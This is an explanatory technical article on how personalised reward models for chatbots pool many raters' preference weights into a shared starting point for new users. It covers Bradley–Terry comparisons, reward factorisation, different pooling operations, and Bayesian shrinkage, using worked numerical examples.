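# Pooling many people's preferences into a shared starting point for personalised reward models

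## What are preference weights, and why borrow other people's?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual method for training a chatbot to give answers that people like. It relies on a second model, called a reward model, which should give higher scores to answers that people are more likely to prefer. An ordinary reward model scores answers the same way for everybody, while a personalised one scores them by one person's preferences.

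The standard design represents a person's preferences as a short list of numbers, called preference weights. Few people will answer enough questions to determine their own weights accurately, so developers often start a new person with weights borrowed from others, such as the average over many people, and adjust them as the person makes choices. Researchers describe these borrowed weights in two quite different ways, and the choice of description affects what we should expect from the weights.

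### Learning from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same approach on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these choices.

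Chatbot developers now work on a much larger scale. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), from Skywork AI, learned from 26 million comparisons curated jointly by people and AI systems.

A choice is not a score, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

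Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If a reward model gives 1.2 to the first answer and 0.4 to the second, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that people will pick the first answer 69% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because only the difference counts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

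Training uses the formula to infer rewards from recorded choices. A computer adjusts the reward model until it assigns those choices as high a probability as possible.

### Whose preferences?

The formula has no term for the person who chose. Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons, and Kang (2026) points out in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that they treat disagreement between people as noise.

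That works well enough when people mostly agree. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider an audience in which 51% prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while giving each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

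They also describe the problem as a game in which a player must pick an answer without knowing which user will judge it. Suppose half the users prefer the first of two answers with probability 0.9 and the other half prefer it with probability 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, so the player succeeds half the time whichever answer she picks. If she knows who the user is before picking, she succeeds 90% of the time, but this knowledge helps only because users' tastes differ.

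Some of these disagreements are about values, not just style. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. A developer can't settle the matter by country either. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred an answer to express.

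To learn such differences, developers need to know which choices came from the same person. Two public datasets record this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 participants and 8,011 conversations, and links every rating to a pseudonymous identity. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons.

### Splitting the reward into shared functions and personal weights

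The obvious use of such data is to train a separate reward model for each person. But that typically takes thousands of comparisons per person, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Reward factorisation is a way round this. It assumes that people judge answers by roughly the same qualities and differ in how much they care about each:

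r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer and u is the person. The symbol φ stands for a small set of basis reward functions that everyone shares, each of which gives the answer a score. The list w_u holds the person's preference weights, one for each basis reward function. The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results.

Suppose there are two basis reward functions, one for length and one for warmth. Ana likes warm answers and hardly minds how long they are, while Ben wants short ones.

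| | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Score of answer 1 (long, friendly) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score of answer 2 (short, neutral) | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Ana's weights | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ben's weights | −1.0 | 0.3 |

For Ana, answer 1 has a reward of 0.2 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.4 and answer 2 has a reward of 0.1. With a difference of 1.3, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 79% chance that she picks answer 1. For Ben, the rewards are −1.7 and −0.5, a difference of −1.2, so the chance that he picks answer 1 is only 23%. The scores in the first two rows are the same for both people, so their disagreement comes entirely from the four weights, two for each person.

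Three groups proposed this form in early 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues, at MIT and Boston University, called their version PReF. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), at Meta and the University of Washington, presented theirs in *LoRe*. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, called theirs a reward-feature model, and they acknowledge that the other two groups proposed the same architecture at the same time. In May 2026, Kang called it the standard representation in work on personalisation.

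Bose and colleagues trace the idea to collaborative ranking, which predates chatbots and infers a person's taste across a large catalogue from a few of their own comparisons and other people's. The data form a table with a row for every user and a column for every item, and most of it is blank. If a few underlying tastes explain most of the table, a computer can fill in the blanks. With chatbots, the items are all possible answers to all possible prompts, which are far too many for a table, so a neural network computes the basis scores instead.

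The computer learns real basis reward functions, which have no names such as "length", from the comparisons made by all the raters (the people whose choices train the shared parts of the model). It learns each rater's weights at the same time. As Barreto and colleagues stress, raters only have to choose between answers, without explaining their criteria. The drawback is that the weights have no fixed meaning. If "length" and "warmth" are replaced with "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth", Ana's weights change from 0.2 and 1.0 to 0.6 and −0.4, but her reward for every answer stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that developers can mix the basis reward functions in any reversible way, provided they undo the mixing in the weights. A preference weight therefore describes a person only in relation to a particular set of basis reward functions, and anyone who wants to infer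 a person's values from their weights first has to find out what those functions measure.

The versions also differ in which weights they allow. In LoRe, a person's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so Ben could not have his −1.0 for length. To represent his preference, the basis would need another function that rewards brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) drops the restriction so that one user can reward what another penalises.

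Preference weights can't express a taste for something the basis reward functions don't measure. Zhang and colleagues say one cause of such gaps is the set of answers people are given to compare. If the chatbot that supplies the answers hardly ever writes a religious one, raters never choose between a religious answer and a secular one, so the data don't show which they would have chosen. A new user who cares about the difference will then look like everyone else, however many answers of the same sort she compares.

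### The new user

A third person, Clara, was not among the raters. She sees the two answers from the table and picks answer 1, the long and friendly one.

Answer 1 is ahead by 1.5 on length and by 1.0 on warmth, so her choice suggests to a developer that 1.5 times her length weight plus her warmth weight is more than zero. Ana's weights satisfy this inequality, but so do a length weight of 1.0 and a warmth weight of −1.0, which would belong to someone who loves long answers and dislikes friendly ones. Even the inequality is uncertain, because Ben's weights don't satisfy it and he would still have made the same choice nearly one time in four.

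With two weights, some well-chosen further comparisons would resolve this. Real models have more weights. Eldagla and colleagues try up to 20 basis reward functions, and Barreto and colleagues up to 128. When Bose and colleagues split the PRISM participants into raters and new users, they had an average of 3.87 comparisons from each new user. Four noisy choices cannot determine eight weights, let alone 128. Many different lists of weights will fit those choices perfectly, and most of those lists will predict the fifth choice badly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *One Adapts to Any* that training a person's parameters from scratch fails because of this overfitting.

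Factorisation already means that a new user needs far fewer weights. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues build on represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, and without shared basis reward functions a new user would need a weight for every one of them. Every new user therefore borrows the basis reward functions from the raters, but a developer can do this without also borrowing the raters' weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation, which wastes what people's preferences have in common.

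The case for borrowing is clearest when a person has made no comparisons. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) studies this "cold start" in software that learns from people's choices among trains, cars, beers and credit cards. The software starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a person's weights, and updates it after each choice. Before the first choice, everything it assumes about the person's tastes comes from the prior.

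Arcanjo and colleagues compare three sources for a prior. The first is other people's choices on the same task. The second is an uninformed prior, centred on zero for every weight. A person whose weights are all zero gives every answer the same reward, so the Bradley–Terry formula returns 50% for every pair and the software has no basis for choosing anything. The third is a language model's guess. Since weights have no natural units, the researchers do not ask the model for weights directly. They ask, for instance, how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour, and convert the reply into weights.

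For chatbots, the usual source is other people's data. Borrowing from them assumes that each new user's hidden weights are a random draw from the same fixed population that earlier users came from, an assumption that *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) states in full. If Clara comes from a different population, the raters' weights may be a poor guide to hers.

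### A portrait or a first guess

Average Ana's and Ben's weights and the result is −0.4 for length and 0.65 for warmth. What do these two numbers describe?

Pooled weights can be read as a description of what somebody values, whether a typical person or the population as a whole. Eldagla and colleagues read them this way when they split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and describe the shared part as capturing preferences common to the population. Barreto and colleagues use the same reading as a criticism, arguing that training one reward model on everybody's comparisons is akin to postulating a single user with average preferences.

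The other reading treats pooled weights as a first guess that the person's own choices are meant to overwrite. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for inferring what a user wants, starts its estimate for a new user near the population average because the alternative is an uninformative default. Puech and colleagues build each new user's prior from earlier users' sessions and revise it during the new session. Cai and colleagues go further and train the starting weights to adapt well, rather than to resemble any one person's weights.

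Eldagla and colleagues interpret their shared part as a description of the population and also use it as the starting point for new users. It can fail at one of these purposes and still serve the other. The average of Ana and Ben gives answer 1 a 51% chance, on a pair about which both of them have a clear view. That describes neither of them correctly, but the average may still be a good first guess if a few choices are enough to move it towards Ana's weights or Ben's. Unlike a description, a first guess also depends on somebody updating it. If Clara never compares any answers, her chatbot will go on treating her as the average of Ana and Ben.

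## How are many people's weights pooled into one?

Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights took one addition and one division for each weight. Developers also pool people's weights in other ways, and different methods can give opposite answers about whether a group likes or dislikes something.

A single basis reward function is enough to show this. Suppose it measures how formal an answer is, and three raters, Dora, Emil and Farah, have weights of 5, −2 and −2. Dora likes formal answers, while Emil and Farah dislike them less strongly. In every pair they compare, one answer scores one point higher for formality than the other. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Dora picks the more formal answer 99.3% of the time, and Emil and Farah each pick it 11.9% of the time.

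### Averaging the weights

The population mean is the sum of the raters' weights divided by the number of raters, N:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

For Dora, Emil and Farah this gives (5 − 2 − 2) / 3 = +0.33, so on average the group likes formality.

Recommender systems used this average for new users before chatbots did. *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2020) presents ConTS, which asks new users a few questions and then recommends businesses, music or videos. ConTS represents each existing user by an embedding, a list of numbers learned from that user's past choices. It starts a new user with the arithmetic mean of these embeddings, rather than the usual zeros, on the reasoning that an unknown user is probably like the average one. Its initial estimate is a bell curve centred on this mean, with the same spread in every direction, and the new user's replies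 then move the centre.

The population mean counts each rater once, but raters with large weights move it further. Dora outweighs Emil and Farah together because 5 is more than 2 + 2. Whether this is appropriate depends partly on what the size of a weight means, which comparisons leave unclear. A larger weight makes a rater's choices more predictable, so Dora's 5 could mean that she cares a great deal about formality, or only that she applies a mild preference very consistently. If she had picked the formal answer every time, no finite weight would fit her choices best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better.

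A developer who distrusts these sizes can divide each rater's weights by their overall length, so that everyone has size 1. The three weights become 1, −1 and −1, and their mean is −0.33, which means the group now dislikes formality. The raters' tastes are the same, but each rater now has equal influence, whereas the first calculation gave more influence to those with large weights.

### Fitting everyone as one person

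The pooled fit treats all the comparisons as if one person had made them and finds the single set of weights that predicts them best. With only one kind of pair, the best weight is the one whose predicted probability equals the share of choices that went to the formal answer. If each rater makes the same number of comparisons, that share is (0.993 + 0.119 + 0.119) / 3 = 0.41. The best weight is therefore ln(0.41 / 0.59), or about −0.36.

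| Operation | Shared weight for formality |
|---|---|
| Population mean of 5, −2, −2 | +0.33 |
| Population mean after rescaling to 1, −1, −1 | −0.33 |
| Pooled fit | −0.36 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that an ordinary reward model with no limit on its flexibility reproduces, for each pair in its training data, the fraction of raters who chose each answer. They describe this result as majority voting.

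The pooled fit differs from the mean because it averages probabilities, and probabilities can't go above 1. If Dora's weight rose from 2 to 5, her chance of picking the formal answer would rise only from 88% to 99%, so the data would reflect little of the increase.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, calculate how much of it disappears. They assume that the differences between answers follow a bell curve centred on zero. The pooled fit then points in the same direction as an average of the raters' weights in which each rater counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their probability of picking the first answer. This quantity is largest for people who choose almost at random and close to zero for those whose choices are nearly certain. With a standard bell curve, it is about 0.075 for Dora and 0.151 for each of the others. Dora therefore counts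 about half as much as each of the others, and the sum 5 × 0.075 − 2 × 0.151 − 2 × 0.151 is negative.

The gap between the pooled fit and the population mean has no upper limit. In another example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people mildly like an option, with a value of +1, and 30% dislike it, with a value of −10. The mean is −2.3, but the pooled fit is about +0.05. If the dislike is −100 instead, the mean falls to −29.3 and the pooled fit barely changes. Aouad and colleagues also compared the two on simulated people modelled on real users. The angle between the pooled fit and the population mean was 63°, where 90° would mean no relation, and they ranked the two answers differently in 12% of pairs.

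*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that even with infinitely many comparisons, the pooled fit converges to a Borda count, a kind of voting rule, rather than the average reward.

The pooled fit remains popular partly because it doesn't need a record of who made which choice, which the population mean usually requires. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the average reward can't in general be learned from anonymous comparisons. In the formality example, a dataset without names shows only that the formal answer won 41% of the time, and three raters each with a weight of −0.36 would produce the same figure.

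Aouad and colleagues get around this by assuming that people's tastes are spread symmetrically about the mean. The majority then chooses the same option in any pair as a person with the mean tastes would. A method that fits only the majority's choice on each pair can therefore recover the direction of the mean, but not its size. On their simulated people, whose tastes were not guaranteed to be symmetric, it reduced the angle from 63° to 41° and the disagreements from 12% to 8%. The tastes of Dora, Emil and Farah are far from symmetric, so the method would follow the majority and get the sign of the mean wrong.

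### Fitting the shared and personal parts together

A third operation estimates the pooled weights and the individuals' weights at the same time. It writes each rater's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

*Convex Multitask Learning with Flexible Task Clusters* (2012) traces the idea of splitting weights into a "mean weight" and a deviation to a 2005 model by Evgeniou and colleagues, which learned several related prediction tasks together.

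Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the split to language models in P-RLHF. Each rater has an embedding, placed before the prompt in the model's input, that is the sum of a generic embedding and a personal offset. New users get the generic embedding alone. Training uses every comparison twice, once with the rater's own embedding and once with the generic one, as if an unknown person had made the choice. The second use is a pooled fit to all raters' comparisons. The researchers set α, which controls the relative weight of the two uses, to 0.5.

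They tried this on ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, but replaced their real choices with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven people always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. With the generic embedding, the model wrote long summaries, much as it did after ordinary training on everyone's choices. With the embeddings of the three who preferred shorter summaries, it wrote nothing.

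Eldagla and colleagues apply the split to preference weights in Reward Basis Decomposition. Since their reward model represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, a basis reward function is a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the matrix V holds one such direction in each column. Multiplying V by a person's weights combines the columns into one direction, which scores answers for that person. Training minimises

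−(1/|D|) Σ log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ ‖Vδ_u‖²

The first sum runs over the comparisons in the dataset D. For each comparison, Δ is the list of numbers for the chosen answer minus the list for the rejected one. The sum gets smaller as the model gives higher probabilities to the choices people made. The other two terms penalise squared length. One, with strength λ_pop, discourages a large shared direction, and the other, with strength λ_δ, discourages large deviations from it.

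Without penalties, the split between shared weights and individual deviations would be arbitrary. Adding 1 to the shared weight for formality and subtracting 1 from everyone's deviation would not change any prediction. The penalties select one of the splits that predict equally well.

Which split they pick follows from the formula. At the minimum, a small change in w̄ or in any δ_u must leave the total unchanged, and combining these conditions gives

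Vw̄ = λ_δ / (λ_pop + λ_δ) × the average of the raters' fitted directions V(w̄ + δ_u)

Eldagla and colleagues used 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ, which makes the fraction 0.999. Their shared direction is therefore almost exactly the mean of the fitted personal directions. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar split in *Personalize at Test Time* to learn people's tastes in AI-generated images across 50 scoring dimensions. They penalise only the deviations, so their shared weights are exactly the mean of the fitted personal weights.

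The shared part still differs from the population mean of the raters' true weights, because the penalty pulls the fitted weights towards one another. If λ_δ is tiny, each rater's fitted weight stays near the true one, so the shared part is close to the population mean. A huge λ_δ removes the deviations and leaves only a pooled fit. Dora, Emil and Farah's shared weight can therefore be anything from +0.33 to −0.36, depending on λ_δ. The sign changes when λ_δ is about 0.0018, assuming each rater gives the same very large number of comparisons and the shared part has no penalty.

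The threshold in the toy example can't be compared with the value of 10, because penalties depend on the units of the scores. But the choice of penalty matters in the same way for real data, and developers don't usually base it on how much strong feelings should count. Eldagla and colleagues tried five values between 0.001 and 10 for each penalty and kept the pair that did best on comparisons held back for tuning. For λ_δ, they kept the largest value, 10.

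Every operation so far produces a single list of weights. Puech and colleagues instead pool past users into a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and share of the population. Dora could then have her own curve, while Emil and Farah could share another.

### Averaging needs a common basis

These calculations work only if everyone's weights refer to the same basis reward functions. Ana's weights were 0.2 for length and 1.0 for warmth, and Ben's were −1.0 and 0.3. If a developer had fitted Ben's weights separately, using "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth", his weights would have been −0.35 and −0.65. Averaging these with Ana's original weights gives −0.075 and 0.175, which are meaningless as weights because the first number mixes a weight for length with a weight for length plus warmth.

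Once everyone uses the same basis, the choice of basis no longer affects the mean reward:

| | First weight | Second weight | Reward of answer 1 | Reward of answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Ana and Ben, using length and warmth | −0.4 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Average of Ana and Ben, using the sum and the difference | 0.125 | −0.525 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Both weights change sign between the rows, but the rewards stay the same. More generally, a change of basis replaces V with VR and each person's list of weights w with R⁻¹w, where R is any invertible matrix. The mean weights w̄ become R⁻¹w̄, so the combined direction is unchanged: VR × R⁻¹w̄ = Vw̄. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only this combined direction and each person's own direction, Vw. They point out that a suitable choice of R can make a single column of V resemble any concept without changing any prediction.

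Even the direction Vw̄ can change considerably with the raters used to fit it. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 raters from the Community Alignment dataset into two halves and fitted each half separately. The cosine between the two shared directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.37. Yet their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and both directions predicted the second half's choices about equally well. Presumably the directions differ mostly in ways that rarely affect the scores of real answers. The two halves agree much more closely on how to rank answers than on the 4,096 numbers that define the direction.

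Some operations do depend on the basis, such as rescaling every rater's weights to size 1. If a developer changes the units of the length feature so that the weights on it become ten times smaller, Ben's weights become −0.1 and 0.3 while Ana's become 0.02 and 1.0. Ben now seems to have weak preferences, and rescaling would magnify his taste for warmth. The penalty that Bai and colleagues use has the same weakness, because it measures the size of the deviation in weights. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of Vδ_u, which doesn't depend on the basis.

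In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The average of several people's weights also meets this requirement, so it is always a set of weights that one person could have. The requirement also prevents most changes of basis, which makes the individual weights less arbitrary, and it stops anyone's weights from growing without limit.

Requiring each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 also prevents LoRe from representing some people's preferences. With one basis reward function, everybody's weight has to be 1, so the model treats Dora, Emil and Farah identically. Eldagla and colleagues confirmed this on invented users with conflicting tastes, where LoRe with a single function correctly predicted 51% of held-out choices and their own method predicted 89%. LoRe caught up when it had two functions, since one can then reward what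 the other penalises. But it still can't represent a preference stronger than those its basis reward functions express. If one function scores formality as Dora does and the other is its exact opposite, Dora's weights are 1 and 0, and Emil's are 0.3 and 0.7. If both functions were only a fifth as strong, no allowed weights would reproduce Dora's or Emil's preferences.

### Whose comparisons count?

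Real raters don't all supply the same amount of data. Suppose Dora makes 300 comparisons, and Emil and Farah make 50 each. The formal answer then wins 77% of the time, and the pooled fit rises from −0.36 to +1.24.

LoRe divides each rater's total loss by the number of comparisons that rater made, so Dora's 300 choices have the same total influence as Emil's 50. Reward Basis Decomposition divides by the size of the whole dataset, so each rater's influence is proportional to the amount of data they gave. The method of Bai and colleagues also adds up all the comparisons.

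There is a statistical case for giving each comparison, rather than each person, equal influence, because 300 choices determine a person's weights much better than 50 do, and a rater with very few could add mostly noise. But the people who answer most may have more time or be paid per answer, and neither is an obvious reason to give their tastes more influence over how a stranger's chatbot first behaves. In the PRISM data that Eldagla and colleagues set aside for testing, participants had between 8 and 32 comparisons each. If the training data were equally uneven, the participant with the most comparisons would count four times as much as the one with the fewest.

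Some studies exclude people before any weighting starts. For most of their Community Alignment experiments, Eldagla and colleagues kept only raters with at least 50 usable comparisons in English, then took 200 of them. Bose and colleagues removed PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations. Filters like these make the fits more reliable, but a rater below the threshold has no effect on the shared starting point, whichever pooling operation is used.

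Barreto and colleagues point out that the average opinion is useful only if the raters resemble the people who will use the system. Equal weighting cannot correct for an unrepresentative group of raters.

### More raters or more comparisons?

Barreto and colleagues also ask how a developer should spend a fixed budget for comparisons. They consider a reward model and two versions of its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts choices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One is its average loss on the raters' comparisons, which developers can see. The other is its average loss over the whole population, which they can't. If m raters make n comparisons each, then with probability at least 1 − q the gap between the two is at most

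(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/q)

A is the variance of the loss across a typical rater's comparisons. B is the variance between raters, and it is large when the model predicts some people much better than others.

The proof treats each rater's average loss as one random draw from the population. The variance of that draw is A/n + B. The first term comes from variation between a rater's comparisons, which averages out as the rater answers more questions. B comes from differences between raters, so asking each rater more questions doesn't reduce it. Bernstein's inequality, a standard result, then turns the variance and the number of raters into the bound.

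Suppose A is 0.04, B is 0.01 and q is 0.05:

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

The first and last rows use the same budget of 1,000 comparisons. Asking the original hundred people unlimited questions lowers the bound only slightly, because the answers give a perfect record of their tastes but no information about anyone else's. The bound falls to zero only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed budget, it is smallest with one comparison per rater.

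The formula applies to a reward model chosen in advance. Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound for a model selected by training. This bound also grows with the variety of models that training could have produced, but the numbers of raters and comparisons affect it in the same way. Both bounds assume that raters are drawn at random from the population of users. Hiring more raters from an unrepresentative group does not reduce the error for users outside it.

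One comparison per rater, however, is a poor choice for estimating the population mean. Recording who made each choice helps only when the same person appears more than once. If everyone appears once, the data are effectively anonymous, and the average reward generally cannot be recovered from them. Collecting one comparison per rater minimises the bound and so suits the pooled fit, but a developer who wants to average people's weights, or to learn basis reward functions that separate one person's tastes from another's, needs repeated comparisons from the same raters.

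## How does the pooled starting point become one person's model?

Once Clara has compared a few answers, a developer can draw on her own choices, which are few and noisy, and on the raters' weights, which describe other people. Shrinkage combines the two by pulling the estimate from her choices towards the pooled value, and it pulls less as she makes more choices.

A developer can get a similar effect by starting a search at the pooled weights and adjusting them to fit a new user's choices, but only if the search stops early. The three factorised methods from early 2025 (PReF, LoRe and reward-feature models) reuse the raters' basis reward functions but fit the new user's weights without using the raters' weights, so they don't shrink her weights towards the raters' average.

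### Shrinking a single weight

Take formality again as the only basis reward function. Suppose that people's weights follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², and that Clara supplies n observations of her own weight, each with an error of variance σ². The average of these observations is her own estimate, ŵ, and its error has variance σ²/n. By Bayes' rule, her most probable weight is the w that minimises

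(ŵ − w)² / (σ²/n) + (w − μ)² / τ²

The first term penalises distance from her own estimate and the second penalises distance from the population mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = μ + k(ŵ − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

So k is the fraction of the way that Clara moves from the mean to her own estimate. Suppose μ = 0, τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and her own estimate is 2:

| Observations | k | Clara's weight | Squared error, own data only | Squared error, with shrinkage |
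|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no estimate | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Across many people drawn from the population, borrowing halves the average error after four observations and makes little difference after 36. Multiplying the top and bottom of k by n/τ² shows why: k = n / (n + σ²/τ²), which here is n / (n + 4). The population mean counts as four extra observations, however many Clara supplies. But a person whose weight really is 2 will typically get an estimate of about 1 after four observations.

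The spread between people, τ², matters as much as the mean. If τ² were 0.1, four observations would move Clara's estimated weight only to 0.18, because a weight of 2 would be very unusual and noise would be a more likely explanation. If τ² were 10, the same observations would move it to 1.82.

In real comparisons, people choose between answers, which doesn't measure their weights directly. When two answers differ by one point and a person is almost undecided between them, one choice carries about as much information about her weight as a measurement with an error variance of 4. More predictable choices carry less information. Someone with a weight of 2 picks the more formal answer 88% of the time, so each of her choices is worth about as much as a measurement with an error variance of 9.5.

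Choices, unlike measurements, can also leave a person without an estimate of their own to shrink. If Clara picks the more formal answer four times out of four, a larger weight always fits her choices better, so no finite weight fits best. Adding the prior makes the best weight finite. Maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of her four choices multiplied by the prior probability of the weight gives a weight of 1.04, which means a 74% chance that she picks the more formal answer next time.

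### Shrinking several weights at once

With several weights, μ and ŵ become lists, and matrices replace the two variances:

w = μ + Σ(Σ + S)⁻¹(ŵ − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of people's weights. It records how much each weight varies between people and which weights tend to rise and fall together. S is the covariance matrix of the errors in Clara's own estimates.

Because the weights are correlated, Clara's choices about one quality can change the estimate for another. Suppose the weights for length and warmth both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5, so people who like warm answers tend to like long ones. Clara has compared only answers of equal length. Her choices alone give a warmth estimate of 2, with an error variance of 1, and shrinkage reduces it to 1.0. Her length weight rises by half that amount, to 0.5. Without the correlation, it would have stayed at 0.

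*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) relies on this effect. Its model learns from earlier people's complete preference profiles. Each answer from a new user then updates its predictions about criteria it hasn't asked her about.

The covariance matrix must use the same basis as the weights. If a developer replaces the basis V with VR, Σ must become R⁻¹Σ(R⁻¹)ᵀ to keep every predicted reward the same. A common shortcut is to penalise the sum of the squared weights. This penalty depends on the basis, and using it amounts to assuming that people vary equally in every weight and that no two weights are correlated.

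### Estimating the mean and the spread

A developer doesn't know μ or Σ in advance. Hierarchical Bayes estimates them from the raters' choices, using a model with two levels. At the upper level, each person's weights are a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ. At the lower level, each person's choices depend on their own weights through a formula such as Bradley–Terry. The method fits both levels together, so each rater's data improve the estimates of μ and Σ, which make the estimates of each rater's weights less noisy.

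*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes one way to fit μ and Σ. It chooses the values that make the observed data most probable, after averaging over every set of weights that each person might have. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the data determine the prior. A fully Bayesian version would keep a probability distribution over μ and Σ as well.

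The variance of the raters' fitted weights overstates τ², because those weights contain noise. If each rater supplies 16 observations with an error variance of 4, the noise in each fitted weight has a variance of 4/16 = 0.25. Fitted weights with a variance of 1.25 therefore suggest a τ² of 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. If their variance were only 0.25, noise would account for all of their differences, so the estimate of τ² would be zero and every new user would get the mean whatever she chose.

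Strong disagreement has the opposite effect, making the mean count for less. Dora, Emil and Farah's weights of 5, −2 and −2 have a mean of 0.33 and a sample variance of about 16.3. With those values, Clara's four observations would give k = 0.94 and a weight of 1.90. One bell curve also fits these three raters badly, which is a reason to consider a mixture of several, as Puech and colleagues do.

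Arcanjo and colleagues point out that μ can depend on a person's characteristics, in which case Clara would start from the average for people like her. They add that a population prior requires earlier users who did a comparable task, not just users from the same population.

Arcanjo and colleagues' own method gets its means from a language model, and they tried to get the spread from it too. They asked the model for a plausible range around each preference, and separately measured how much its replies varied when they repeated the question. Both gave priors far too narrow to learn from, and the stated ranges had to be about 16 times wider. With a spread that small, k stays close to zero, so a person's choices hardly count. They instead used one fixed spread for every weight.

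### A prior is not an initialisation

An initialisation is the set of values an optimiser starts from. It differs from a prior, which is part of the quantity being optimised and so affects the best answer wherever the search begins.

Gradient descent is the standard way to search. It repeatedly moves the weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Suppose the loss from Clara's own data is a quadratic, (h/2)(w − ŵ)², where h measures how sharply it curves. The gradient is h(w − ŵ), so a step with learning rate α changes w to

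w − αh(w − ŵ)

Each step multiplies the gap between w and ŵ by (1 − αh). After t steps from μ, a fraction (1 − αh)ᵗ of the original gap is left:

w_t = ŵ + (1 − αh)ᵗ(μ − ŵ)

With μ = 0, ŵ = 2 and αh = 0.5, one step brings Clara to 1.0, exactly where the prior put her after four observations. This is no coincidence, because stopping after t steps gives the same answer as a prior with variance ((1 − αh)⁻ᵗ − 1) / h. Clara's four observations make h = n/σ² = 1:

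| Steps | Clara's weight | Variance of the equivalent prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 1,023 |

Grant and colleagues take this equivalence from a 1996 result by Santos and use it to interpret meta-learning, which trains the starting values. They show that it is exact for linear regression with squared error, even with many weights. The covariance of the equivalent prior depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the limit on steps as a "locality" prior over reward functions, and notes that the Gaussian interpretation is exact only for a quadratic likelihood. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't quadratic, so the equivalence is only approximate for chatbots.

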